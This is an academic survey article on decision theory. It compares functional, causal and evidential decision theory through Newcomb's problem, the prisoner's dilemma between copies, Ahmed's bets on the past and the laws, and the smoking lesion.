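# Academic decision theorists who share conclusions or methods with functional decision theory

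## Functional decision theory and the two theories it opposes

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when she is uncertain what her options will bring. Most schools agree that she should maximise expected utility, which means weighting the value of each possible outcome by its probability and taking the option with the highest total. They disagree about which probabilities to use. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. Evidentialists, who follow evidential decision theory (EDT), choose the act with the highest expected value conditional on their choosing it, whether or not the act causes the outcome. Followers of functional decision theory (FDT), a newer proposal, regard their choice as the output of a mathematical function that other people, predictors or machines may also be computing. They choose the output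 that would have the best results if produced everywhere the function runs.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) is the fullest statement of FDT. It was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit outside the universities. Levinstein and Soares (2020) then argued for FDT to academic philosophers in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, published in the *Journal of Philosophy*. Both papers credit related ideas to the philosophers Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. Other academics arrive at some of the same recommendations through their own arguments.

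### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the standard test case in 1969. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only B (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). Before she arrived, a predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the $1,000,000 in B if and only if he expected her to take only B. Nothing she does now will change what B contains.

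An evidentialist compares the payoffs she should expect given each choice. Assume that her utility is measured in dollars and that the predictor is 99% accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers alike. If she one-boxes, B is full with probability 0.99, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she two-boxes, B is full with probability 0.01, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes one box. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher conditional expectation as long as the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

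A CDT agent reasons that B is already full or empty, so neither choice alters her probability p that it is full. One-boxing is therefore worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of p. Philosophers say that two-boxing dominates one-boxing, meaning that it never does worse in any given state of the world, and here it does better whether B is full or empty.

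Followers of CDT know that this reasoning costs them money. A predictor who can follow the argument leaves B empty, so they typically go home with $1,000 while one-boxers go home with a million. Their usual reply is that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person has simply had bad luck in meeting him. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that he responds only to the act he foresees, not to the reasoning behind it, so anybody can collect the million by predictably taking one box. They contrast him with a predictor who pays people for following one particular rule, such as picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet. That is a good answer to the charge of rigging, but a follower of CDT can grant that the game is fair and still insist that the contents of the box do not depend on what she does.

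### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

The predictor is an odd figure, and some readers find the same conflict easier to see without him. Suppose that an agent and her exact psychological copy sit in separate rooms with no means of communication. Each must cooperate or defect, each cares only about her own winnings, and each knows that the other reasons just as she does. The agent's own winnings, in the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, are these:

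| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

A CDT agent reasons that her choice has no effect in the other room and that defecting gets her an extra $1,000 whatever her copy does. She defects, her copy does the same, and each leaves with $1,000. An evidentialist cooperates because she treats her own cooperation as excellent evidence that her copy will cooperate. An FDT agent also cooperates, but she reasons that the same reasoning is taking place in both rooms and will reach the same conclusion in each. She is therefore choosing between the two outcomes in which their choices match, and she prefers the one that pays her $1,000,000.

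The calculations are the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the copy's cooperation taking the place of the full box. David Lewis, a defender of CDT, argued in 1979 that the two problems have the same structure.

### The three rules side by side

Let x stand for what the agent has observed, o for a possible outcome, and U(o) for its value to her. Let F be her decision function, which takes her beliefs, goals and observations and returns an act. Each rule is a sum over outcomes, and she chooses the act a for which the sum is largest:

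- EDT: Σ P(o | x, Act = a) · U(o)
- CDT: Σ P(o | x, do(Act = a)) · U(o)
- FDT: Σ P(o | do(F(x) = a)) · U(o)

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who represents causal beliefs as a graph with arrows running from causes to effects. Conditioning on an act, as in EDT, means learning that it happened and revising one's beliefs about everything correlated with it, including its causes. Intervening on an act, as in CDT, means setting it directly. The agent cuts the arrows that lead into the act, works out what changes downstream, and leaves everything else alone.

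In Newcomb's problem, the graph has arrows from the agent's earlier predisposition to both her act and the prediction, which determines the contents of B. The predisposition is a common cause of the act and the prediction, and makes them correlated. When a CDT agent sets her act, she cuts the arrow from predisposition to act. This leaves the prediction unchanged, so p stayed the same in her calculation.

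An FDT agent replaces the predisposition with F(x) and intervenes there, which leaves both outgoing arrows in place. Setting F(x) to "one-box" makes her take one box and makes B full with probability 0.99, while setting it to "two-box" makes her take both and leaves B full with probability 0.01. Her expectations are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as the evidentialist's, although she calculates them by intervening, as CDT does. The philosopher Alexander Kocurek, who himself favours CDT, describes the function's output in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* as in effect a common cause of the decision and the prediction.

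All three rules give the same answer when an act is correlated only with its effects, as in most everyday choices. EDT and FDT diverge when the correlation has some other source, such as a gene that causes both a habit and a disease.

Moving the point of intervention also changes what counts as dominance. Levinstein and Soares argue for this with a case of their own in *Cheating Death in Damascus*. Death, a perfect predictor, has already decided where he will wait for an agent tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and in either city she gets 0 if Death is there and 1,000 if he is not. She can also climb Mount Olympus, which is worth 500 if Death is there, because she gets to talk with the gods, and −1 if he is elsewhere. Wherever Death is, each city beats the mountain, so no CDT agent climbs. Yet everyone who goes to a city gets 0 and everyone who climbs gets 500. An FDT agent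 climbs because she treats Death's location as varying with her decision, which means she cannot get 1,000. An evidentialist also climbs. A committed two-boxer may accept the result, but it is harder to attribute to a predictor who rewards irrationality.

### Subjunctive dependence

FDT needs a relation between agent and predictor that is weaker than causation and stronger than correlation, which Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. They explain it with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. If one displays 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other will too. Neither calculator affects the other, and they may differ in design. Their outputs match because both subjunctively depend on the same function, which each calculator computes.

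An imperfect match weakens the dependence but does not remove it. A cosmic ray might corrupt one calculator's display, for example, or a predictor might be right only 99% of the time. Causal dependence is a special case, since a scribe who copies down the calculator's answer would have written something else had the answer been different. Correlation alone is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

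Levinstein and Soares apply the distinction to predictors. Suppose that 99% of blue-eyed people two-box, and that a predictor goes by eye colour alone. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this takes both boxes, because the prediction does not depend on the output of her function. A prediction can depend on that output even if the predictor does not run a copy of her. An appointment book that reliably lists where she will be is enough.

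Calculators on Earth share a long history of arithmetic and engineering, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this common cause isn't needed to explain why calculators agree. Two calculators built independently at opposite ends of the universe would also agree, and no shared event would explain why.

FDT requires an agent to reason about impossible cases. What a given function returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so when an FDT agent compares two candidate outputs of her function, at least one of them is impossible. A conditional whose "if" clause could not be true, such as "if this function returned a different value", is called a counterpossible, and philosophers have no agreed method for evaluating such conditionals. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the "main drawback" of FDT relative to CDT. In their formula, they assume that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends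 on what.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) doubts that the gap is a technicality. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood, so the agent could conclude that if she two-boxed, the box would hold a million dollars, or anything else. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow from conjectures that may be false, and that an agent needs to answer only narrow questions about predictors. Schwarz suggests an easier approach, which Kocurek develops, in which the agent supposes that her decision procedure, whichever one it is, selects a given act. That could be true, since she might have had a different procedure. Kocurek finds that this reading still yields one-boxing, and he thinks it suits people, who rarely know what function they compute. The difficulty returns for an agent who is certain of her function,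 as a program with access to its own source code might be.

### Three commitments

FDT combines three commitments that a theorist could accept separately. One is that an agent should take logical dependence into account, treating the predicted act and the actual act as varying together even though neither causes the other.

An agent who follows FDT evaluates the output of her function, not the movement of her body. Levinstein and Soares put it as a slogan: "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The resulting advice is still about which act to perform. She keeps her own function and asks what would follow if it returned a different output, rather than choosing among rival functions. Because others may compute the same function, the consequences she considers can extend well beyond her own life, and Schwarz uses an example to object to this. A man is sure that having children would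 make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Had FDT's output been "no children", the man would probably not exist. He prefers a miserable life to none, so if he follows FDT he has children and is worse off than a CDT agent would be. The example requires father and son to compute the same function on relevantly similar inputs, which is a strong assumption about two human beings, but if it holds, the conclusion does seem to follow.

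The remaining commitment is that the agent evaluates the output over all the situations in which her function runs, including ones she can see she is not in. This is reflected in the formulas: in EDT and CDT the agent takes the observation x as given, whereas in FDT x appears only inside F(x), where it determines which output she is choosing.

A version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent shows the difference. The predictor fills B if and only if he expects the agent to leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. When they see both boxes full, CDT and EDT agents compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both. An FDT agent asks what she would get on average if her function returned each answer to the sight of two full boxes. Assuming she would take both boxes if B were empty, "one-box" gets her 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and "two-box" gets her 0.01 ×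 $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. So she takes only B, even though she can see the $1,000 in A.

Schwarz calls recommendations of this sort insane, since the agent can see that the money is there, and adds that a CDT agent does better given those boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that 99 times in 100, people inclined to take both boxes will find B empty. Schwarz is evaluating the choice an agent makes given the boxes on offer, while Yudkowsky and Soares are evaluating a way of choosing across all the ways the game might go, so neither evaluation refutes the other.

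A theorist could accept logical dependence and still treat what she sees as settled, in which case she would two-box here. *Updateless decision theories*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, divides FDT's close relatives in the same way. Some consider the agent's behaviour under every input she might have received, others only under the input she did receive. Theories of the first kind naturally evaluate policies, which are rules that fix in advance what to do after each possible observation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that ranks whole policies, although the formula in their paper ranks one output at a time. They say the choice between the two versions matters only in certain problems with several agents.

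### Comparing other positions with FDT

One-boxing alone is a poor test of how close an academic's position is to FDT. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, note that several theories besides EDT, including FDT, recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Three questions give a better measure. Does the position give the same verdicts as FDT, with transparent boxes as well as opaque ones? Does it rely on the same kind of dependence as FDT, in which two things match because they compute the same function, or only on evidence, causation or a correlation between players? Does its author evaluate acts, decisions or policies?

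## Ahmed's argument that choices should follow the evidence

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, recommends one-boxing, as followers of FDT do, but his reasons don't involve algorithms. He defended evidential decision theory (EDT) at length in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), three years before Yudkowsky and Soares published their paper on FDT. His shorter introduction, *Evidential Decision Theory* (2021), sums the theory up as "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." The news value of an act is how much the agent would welcome learning that she was going to perform it, which is the conditional expected value in the EDT formula.

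Ahmed distrusts causation and calls it "a pointless superstition" on the first page of the 2014 book. Schwarz, in *Reading Evidence, Decision and Causality*, shares his distrust of metaphysics but denies that followers of CDT need any. They can ask what would happen if the agent chose each act, without positing a special causal relation. Ahmed also argues that EDT is simpler because an evidentialist needs no causal information. Schwarz grants that it is conceptually simpler, but says it looks easier to apply partly because Ahmed starts from preferences that already rank propositions by news value. Neither the distrust of causation nor the simplicity of EDT settles much, and most of Ahmed's argument rests on particular decision problems.

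Those problems all reflect Ahmed's view that a person's deliberation is as open to outside influence as her digestion. He treats her choice as an event like any other, from which she can learn about other events, including past ones. He thinks EDT and CDT conflict in few real situations, and he dismisses most of the supposed examples, including a well-known case about smoking. The exceptions he accepts are prisoner's dilemmas between people who think alike.

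### The wealth of one-boxers

Ahmed's main argument for one-boxing is known as "Why ain'cha rich?", after the taunt that a one-boxer might aim at a two-boxer who claims to be rational. *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (Ahmed and Price, 2012) argues that one-boxers get more on average than two-boxers, and that everyone can see this in advance. CDT therefore commits its followers to an option that they can foresee will do worse on average.

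Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich? (EDC, ch.7, part 1)*, restates the usual reply, that the predictor rewards irrationality, by comparing the options each player had. A one-boxer who left with $1,000,000 could have taken $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who left with $1,000 would have left with nothing by one-boxing. Comparing their final wealth is like concluding that a first-class ticket would make you rich because people in first class are richer than people in economy.

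Ahmed agrees that two-boxing is the best act given the agent's situation, but says that this "looks beside the point". He thinks causal theorists simply have an intuition that it matters what would have happened had they acted otherwise, and that they keep it despite overwhelming evidence that people who ignore such facts do better. Schwarz objects that evidentialists also have an intuition, which leads them to give up a guaranteed $1,000. Dmitri Gallow offers causal theorists another way to connect rationality with money. A character in his *Riches and Rationality* concludes that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth she creates over the long run, which may differ from the wealth she ends up with.

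### Arntzenius's bets on baseball

Frank Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, argues that a rational person should never be able to foresee that she will regret her decision, and that evidentialists sometimes can. One of his examples also turns the wealth argument against them. A bettor must back either the Yankees, who win 90% of the time, or the Red Sox, who win the other 10%. Before she bets, a perfect predictor tells her whether her bet will win or lose. The amounts she stands to gain or lose are these:

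| | Backs the Yankees | Backs the Red Sox |
|---|---|---|
| **Told she will win** | +$1 | +$2 |
| **Told she will lose** | −$2 | −$1 |

An evidentialist backs the Red Sox whatever she hears, because that bet leaves her a dollar better off in both rows. A CDT agent backs the Yankees, reasoning that her bet has no effect on the game and that the Yankees usually win. Backing the Yankees has an expected value of 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70, and backing the Red Sox has an expected value of 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70. Over a season of such bets, the CDT agent makes money and the evidentialist loses it. Even the evidentialist would back the Yankees if she had to bet before hearing the prediction, and she knows that either message will change her mind.

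The CDT calculation holds if the bettor was evenly undecided when she heard the prediction, because she is then still 90% confident that the Yankees will win. It can fail otherwise. For example, if she fully expected to back the Yankees and hears that she will lose, she should infer that the Red Sox are about to win, and CDT then tells her to switch to the Red Sox. Ahmed and Price argue that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong set of bets.

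In the 2014 book Ahmed argues that the right set is the people who share the agent's evidence when she chooses, because what matters is what she can foresee on that evidence. A bettor who knows that she will win can foresee $2 from a bet on the Red Sox and only $1 from a bet on the Yankees. Among people with her information, those who back the Red Sox do better, so he denies that the evidentialist takes a foreseeably worse option.

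Schwarz accepts that this is consistent but asks why anyone else should adopt that sense of "foreseeable". Judging a decision rule by its expected payoff conditional on the agent's evidence amounts to checking whether it agrees with EDT, so the argument now has EDT as a premise.

The dispute is over which people count as facing the same choice. Ahmed groups people by what they know, and in Newcomb's problem one-boxers do better on this grouping. Schwarz groups them by every relevant fact outside their control, including what box B contains, and within each of his groups two-boxers get $1,000 more. FDT's supporters group people more broadly than either. In the version with transparent boxes, they treat someone who sees a full box and someone who sees an empty one as facing the same problem, and on this grouping FDT agents do better than everyone else. Schwarz admits that he has no neutral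 argument for his grouping, and he thinks the other two camps have none for theirs.

If he is right, the wealth argument cannot establish EDT. It also cannot distinguish EDT from FDT in Newcomb's problem, since followers of both collect the million. David Lewis complained that an evidentialist manages the news and so "commends the ostrich as rational". Isaacs and Levinstein think Lewis was right about EDT but wrong to rest the charge on Newcomb's problem, because FDT recommends the same choice there.

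### Two bets that beat two others

Ahmed also attacks the simplest argument for two-boxing, that a one-boxer could always have had $1,000 more. He thinks this argument relies on the general principle that it is irrational to choose an option if you know that some identifiable alternative would have left you better off. He describes a case in which followers of CDT break a version of this principle. Weirich (2015) sets out the case in his review of *Evidence, Decision and Causality*.

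The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if and only if the predictor expected one-boxing. After choosing, but before opening the box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75. Betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Two of the possible sequences pay as follows:

| | One-boxing predicted | Two-boxing predicted |
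|---|---|---|
| **Take both, bet "right"** | $100 − $75 = $25 | $0 + $25 = $25 |
| **Take one, bet "wrong"** | $100 − $25 = $75 | $0 + $75 = $75 |

If the predictor is right more than 75% of the time, a CDT agent will bet that he was right. Knowing this, she will take both boxes if she thinks he probably predicted she would. She then gets $25, though another sequence of choices would have given her $75 whatever the prediction was.

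Weirich answers that an agent directly controls only her current choice. She controls a sequence indirectly, through its separate steps, so a causal theorist can apply the principle to single choices and refuse to extend it to sequences. Ahmed doubts that causal theorists have any independent motive for treating the two differently. Weirich's distinction between direct and indirect control gives them one, but a reader who finds the sure extra $1,000 decisive in Newcomb's problem may wonder why the sure extra $50 should not matter.

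### Betting on the Past

In his best-known example, Ahmed replaces the predictor with the history of the universe. Bob offers Alice a choice between two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2 now. Alice is highly confident that determinism is true, meaning that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens, including her choice. She also believes that she is choosing freely.

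| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Bet 1** | +$10 | −$1 |
| **Bet 2** | +$1 | −$10 |

Let p be Alice's probability for P. If she follows CDT, she reasons that nothing she does now can change the past, so she uses the same p for both bets. Bet 1 is worth 10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1, and Bet 2 is worth p − 10(1 − p) = 11p − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more for every value of p, so she takes it.

If determinism holds, P is true exactly when Alice takes Bet 2, so she loses $1 if she takes Bet 1 and wins $1 if she takes Bet 2. The outcomes of +$10 and −$10 cannot happen, yet her calculation depends on them. An evidentialist compares the two outcomes that can happen and takes Bet 2.

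Boris Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* explains how causal decision theory comes to consider these impossible outcomes. Many causal theorists follow Lewis's account of what would have happened if someone had acted differently. To evaluate what would have happened if Alice had acted differently, they imagine a world with almost exactly the same history, in which a "small miracle", a tiny violation of the laws, occurs shortly before she acts. P concerns the more distant past, so its truth value stays the same. Alice therefore counts in Bet 1's favor a $10 win that could occur only if the laws were violated.

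Kment agrees with Ahmed that Bet 2 is the rational choice, but other causal theorists do not. Weirich points out that the case resembles Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. If P is false, Alice loses $1 on Bet 1 but would have lost $10 on Bet 2, so Bet 1 was still the better choice. Someone who would two-box against a perfect predictor therefore has no new reason to choose Bet 2.

Schwarz, in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, suspects that the argument depends largely on its wording. On a natural reading, Alice can make "the past is such as to cause Alice to take Bet 2" false by taking Bet 1. Whether it is true is then within her control, and CDT also recommends Bet 2. CDT makes the same recommendation if Bob finds out whether P is true by watching which bet she takes, because her winnings then depend on her act.

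The two theories recommend different bets only if P describes the remote past in its own terms, for example as a long list of possible states of the universe 10,000 years ago, each of which would lead, by the laws of nature, to Alice taking Bet 2. Ahmed also replaces the loose wording with a more precise one. Schwarz's intuition about the precise version, so far as he has one, favours Bet 1, because P now works like a prediction that Alice cannot influence. That weakens the example as an argument against CDT, since few readers have a settled intuition about bets on lists of possible past states.

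### Betting on the Laws

Schwarz finds a companion case harder to dismiss. Alice has strong evidence for L, a deterministic theory of the laws of nature. She must either affirm L by raising her hand or deny it by lowering her hand, and she wants only to say something true. It seems obvious that she should affirm L.

If she follows CDT, she holds the past fixed and considers two cases. In the first, the past is such that she will lower her hand if L is true. Raising it would then mean that L is false, so she would certainly be affirming a falsehood, while lowering it leaves a small chance that her denial is true. In the second, the past is such that she will raise her hand if L is true. If she raised it, her affirmation would probably be true, but lowering it would mean that L is false, so her denial would certainly be true. Lowering her hand is better in both cases, so she denies a theory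 that she is nearly sure is correct.

Some philosophers respond by holding the laws fixed instead. Cian Dorr argues that, if determinism is true and Alice had acted otherwise, the past would have been slightly different all the way back. With that account of counterfactuals, a theory that evaluates each act by what would happen if she chose it gives Ahmed's preferred answer to both bets. Ahmed objects that the past does not depend causally on the present in this way, so the theory should no longer be called "causal".

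Kment shows that the repair also fails in a new example. He keeps the payoffs of Betting on the Past but changes the proposition, which is now about whether the laws, applied to yesterday's actual state of the universe, rule out raising one's arm. Someone who holds the laws fixed must treat its truth as beyond her control, so she takes the losing bet.

Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren explore other responses in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021). One is to calculate with impossible worlds, in which the same past and the same laws coexist with a different act. Another is to deny that Betting on the Laws is a genuine decision problem, so that CDT gives no verdict. Schwarz also leans towards the view that CDT gives no verdict, though for different reasons, and he extends it to Betting on the Past.

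### Elga's proof and two responses

Adam Elga sharpened the difficulty in *Confessions of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2022) by connecting the bet on the laws to Newcomb's problem. Melissa Fusco restates his proof and then replies to it in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (2023). Suppose an agent is confident in a deterministic theory D. Let H be the proposition that the past is such that, if D is true, she will raise her hand. She faces two problems.

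In the first case, raising her hand wins a prize if D is true, and keeping it down wins the same prize if D is false. She should surely raise it. In the second case, she receives $1,000,000 if H is true, whatever she does, and another $1,000 if she keeps her hand down. This is a Newcomb problem in which raising her hand corresponds to one-boxing, so a CDT agent keeps it down.

Write P_up and P_down for the probabilities she uses when she supposes that she raises her hand or keeps it down. The argument that these two choices conflict takes four steps:

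1. To raise her hand in the first problem she needs P_up(D) > P_down(not-D).
2. To keep it down in the second, however small the extra prize, she needs P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H).
3. If she raises her hand and D is true, H must be true, so P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H).
4. If she keeps it down and H is true, D must be false, so P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D).

Steps 2 to 4 together imply P_up(D) ≤ P_up(H) ≤ P_down(H) ≤ P_down(not-D), which contradicts step 1. So no set of probabilities justifies both choices. Someone who accepts impossible worlds will reject steps 3 and 4, which give contradictory combinations a probability of zero even under supposition.

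Fusco gives a different reply, drawing on Brian Skyrms's version of CDT, in which an agent's probabilities shift while she deliberates. As the agent leans towards raising her hand, she gains evidence about what the laws and the past determined she would do, and she updates on it as she would on any other evidence. Fusco therefore argues against Elga's assumption that the causal theorist must evaluate both problems by applying CDT's kind of supposition to the same starting probabilities. If the reply succeeds, a causal theorist can bet on the laws and still two-box, although her choices then depend partly on evidence from her own leanings.

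Kment concedes more, arguing that an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts that her decision does not causally affect. This amounts to using EDT if she supposes that those facts determine her act, and CDT if she supposes that they do not. Her overall evaluation is a weighted average of the two, with weights that depend on how likely she thinks it is that such facts determine her act.

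In Betting on the Past, Alice is confident of determinism, so she takes Bet 2. By the same rule, someone certain that past facts determine her act would use the evidentialist's figures in Newcomb's problem and take one box. Kment accepts that he departs from orthodox CDT on some versions of that problem, and he restricts the dominance principle that supports two-boxing. He concedes a good deal to Ahmed, but his answer depends on the agent's opinion about determinism. That opinion matters much less for an FDT agent, since a prediction can depend on her decision function whether or not the universe is deterministic.

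### Selling boxes to a causal decision theorist

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (2021), by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, uses a more ordinary transaction than a bet on the state of the universe 10,000 years ago. A seller offers two closed boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may purchase one or neither. The seller has already put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy. Her predictions are right 75% of the time.

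The seller expects the buyer to take at most one box, so at least one of the two contains $3. The buyer's probabilities that each box is full therefore add up to at least 1, so she must give at least one box a probability of 0.5 or higher. A CDT agent regards the contents as settled, so she values that box at 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 or more and pays $1 for it. But whichever box she buys, there is a 75% chance that the seller predicted her choice and left that box empty. The box contains 0.25 × $3 = $0.75 on average, so she loses an average of $0.25.

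An evidentialist uses the $0.75 figure and keeps her money. An FDT agent does the same if the seller's prediction depends on the output of her decision function. In a second scenario, the buyer can pay a small fee in advance to avoid the offer. A CDT agent who expects to lose $0.25 on the offer will pay a fee below that amount. She therefore accepts a certain loss when she could have kept her money by refusing both the fee and the boxes.

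A causal theorist can reply, much as she does to Newcomb's problem, that someone who walks away has usually left two full boxes behind and would have made $2 by buying either. This reply is consistent, but it is harder to say here that a buyer who loses money had only bad options, because she could have kept her money by doing nothing.

The example also depends on the buyer being unable to randomise. If she could choose a box by tossing a coin, the seller could not predict her choice more than half the time. The box she bought would then contain $3 at least half the time, and she would gain $0.50 or more on average. The seller can therefore exploit a CDT agent only if she cannot make herself unpredictable, or if the seller refuses to deal with people who toss coins.

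Other causal theorists change the rule of choice. On one proposal, an option is acceptable only if it still looks best once the agent expects to take it. Buying the first box fails this test, because an agent who expects to buy it should think that it is probably empty and the second is probably full. Buying the second box fails in the same way. Walking away fails too, because an agent who expects to walk away should think that both boxes are probably full. The proposal therefore rules out every option, including walking away, which would have saved the agent money.

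Weirich describes a different repair, in which an agent considers each option's expected utility on the assumption that she takes it. The buyer would then keep her money. But if an agent simply compares these expected utilities in Newcomb's problem, she takes one box, as an evidentialist does. A causal theorist who wants to keep two-boxing needs a reason to use the method in the buyer's problem but not in Newcomb's.

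Ahmed had already argued against repairs of this kind, using a case from Andy Egan. A man can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like a world without them and is confident that he is not one, so under CDT he should press the button. But only a psychopath would press it, and the repair allows him not to press it.

Ahmed adds a second button that has the same effect as the first and costs a little to press, but pressing it is no sign of psychopathy. The man now prefers the second button to doing nothing, the first button to the second because it is cheaper, and doing nothing to the first, so his preferences are circular. Weirich replies that the grounds for a preference can change with the options available, so the circle need not be irrational.

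### Impossible acts and impossible functions

As far as is known, Ahmed has not published an article or chapter devoted to FDT. He does know of the work, since his 2021 book cites both Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and *Cheating Death in Damascus*, along with two earlier papers from the same institute. He also edited a 2018 collection, *Newcomb's Problem*, in which Preston Greene mentions FDT in a chapter on judging decision theories by their success. Ahmed's views come closest to FDT in a complaint about CDT that he partly shares with FDT's supporters.

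Yudkowsky and Soares attribute CDT's mistakes to "impossible interventions". A CDT agent imagines changing her act but not the function that produces it, so in a prisoner's dilemma with her exact copy, she imagines defecting while the same reasoning leads the copy to cooperate. Ahmed's examples involve a physical impossibility instead. Alice imagines taking Bet 1 after a past that, given the laws of nature, guarantees that she takes Bet 2. Yudkowsky, Soares and Ahmed all object to an agent giving weight to combinations of events that she has reason to believe will never occur.

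An evidentialist does not intervene, so she never has to suppose anything she regards as impossible. An FDT agent still needs counterpossibles, and an evidentialist could fairly say that FDT's supporters have exchanged one impossible supposition for another. They can answer that theirs is worth making because it lets an agent ignore correlations that do not result from her decision, such as a predictor's reliance on eye colour.

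It is not obvious which bet an FDT agent would take in Betting on the Past. If P says that the past and the laws lead her to take Bet 2, they do so through her deliberation. Whether P is true then plausibly depends on the output of her function, and she takes Bet 2, as Ahmed recommends. If P only lists ancient states of the universe, she must decide whether the state of the world 10,000 years ago depends on that output, and FDT's formula needs the answer as an input.

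## Where Ahmed's evidentialism and functional decision theory give different advice

An evidentialist and a follower of FDT both take one box in Newcomb's problem, and both cooperate with an exact copy of themselves. They can disagree when an act is correlated with something that does not depend on the agent's decision function, or when the agent has already seen evidence that bears on the outcome.

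### The smoking lesion

Skyrms published the oldest of the disputed cases in 1980. It is set in an imaginary world where smoking does not cause lung cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. She cannot tell directly whether she has the lesion.

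If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, the figures match those of Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist expects $990,000 if she refrains and $11,000 if she smokes, so she refrains. But refraining doesn't prevent this cancer, and almost everyone agrees that she should smoke. An FDT agent smokes because, in her calculation, changing the output of her function changes whether she smokes but not the probability of cancer.

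Yudkowsky argues for treating a lesion differently from a predictor by considering which binding commitments a CDT agent would accept before the prediction is final or the cancer spreads. She would commit to taking one box in Newcomb's problem, because that makes the million more likely, but she would not commit to never smoking, because that does nothing for her health.

Evidentialists have a well-known answer, the "tickle defence", which Ellery Eells developed in the 1980s and Ahmed endorses in his 2014 book. Schwarz explains it in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. The lesion presumably makes people smoke by giving them a craving, which a person can usually feel. Once she has noticed the craving, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. Suppose that only people with the lesion have the craving, and that she feels it. Her chance of cancer is then 99% whether or not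 she smokes. Smoking is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 and refraining is worth $10,000, so an evidentialist smokes, as an FDT agent does.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede most of this. To formalize the problem, they have to assume that the agent does not know her own desires, and they agree with Eells that this is contrived. They add that the correlation could not hold in a population of evidentialists, since none of them would smoke. They call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. Yet the abstract of their paper lists the smoking lesion among the cases where FDT does better than EDT.

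Schwarz is less convinced by the tickle defence, which requires that the lesion work through a desire and that the agent know what she desires. Bas van Fraassen proposed a lesion that instead affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent is then choosing only whether to try to smoke, and trying is no sign of the lesion. Schwarz accepts that reply, but he sees no reason why a rational person must know her desires. Ahmed suggests that she could not apply a decision rule otherwise. Schwarz answers that the rule only requires her to choose what is best by the desires she has, which she can do without being able to report them.

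Ahmed also suggests that she would discover her desire while making up her mind, as she grew confident that she was going to smoke. Schwarz thinks the discovery comes too late, because smoking is still bad news until she is certain, and by then she has finished deciding.

Schwarz then constructs a harder version. A gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. Everyone else has at most a weak desire. The agent doesn't carry the gene but doesn't know this. Since every carrier smokes, refraining would assure her that she lacks the gene, so an evidentialist refrains. An FDT agent would presumably smoke, because her genes do not depend on what her function returns. Schwarz is not fully sure that the story is coherent, and it is hard to picture someone who cannot tell a mild fondness for cigarettes from an irresistible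 craving. EDT and FDT can therefore differ over lesion cases, but this example requires an agent who is unusually ignorant of her own desires.

The tickle defence also creates a problem for Ahmed. Eells applied it to Newcomb's problem, arguing that the prediction and the choice both arise from beliefs and desires that the agent can detect in herself. If so, her choice gives her no further evidence about box B, and an evidentialist takes both boxes. Ahmed needs the defence to succeed in lesion cases but fail in cases with predictors. He could say that a good predictor foresees the choice itself, so that two people with the same known desires who chose differently would still find different contents in box B. This is close to the distinction that FDT's supporters make, though an evidentialist bases it on what the agent already knows rather than on what depends on her decision.

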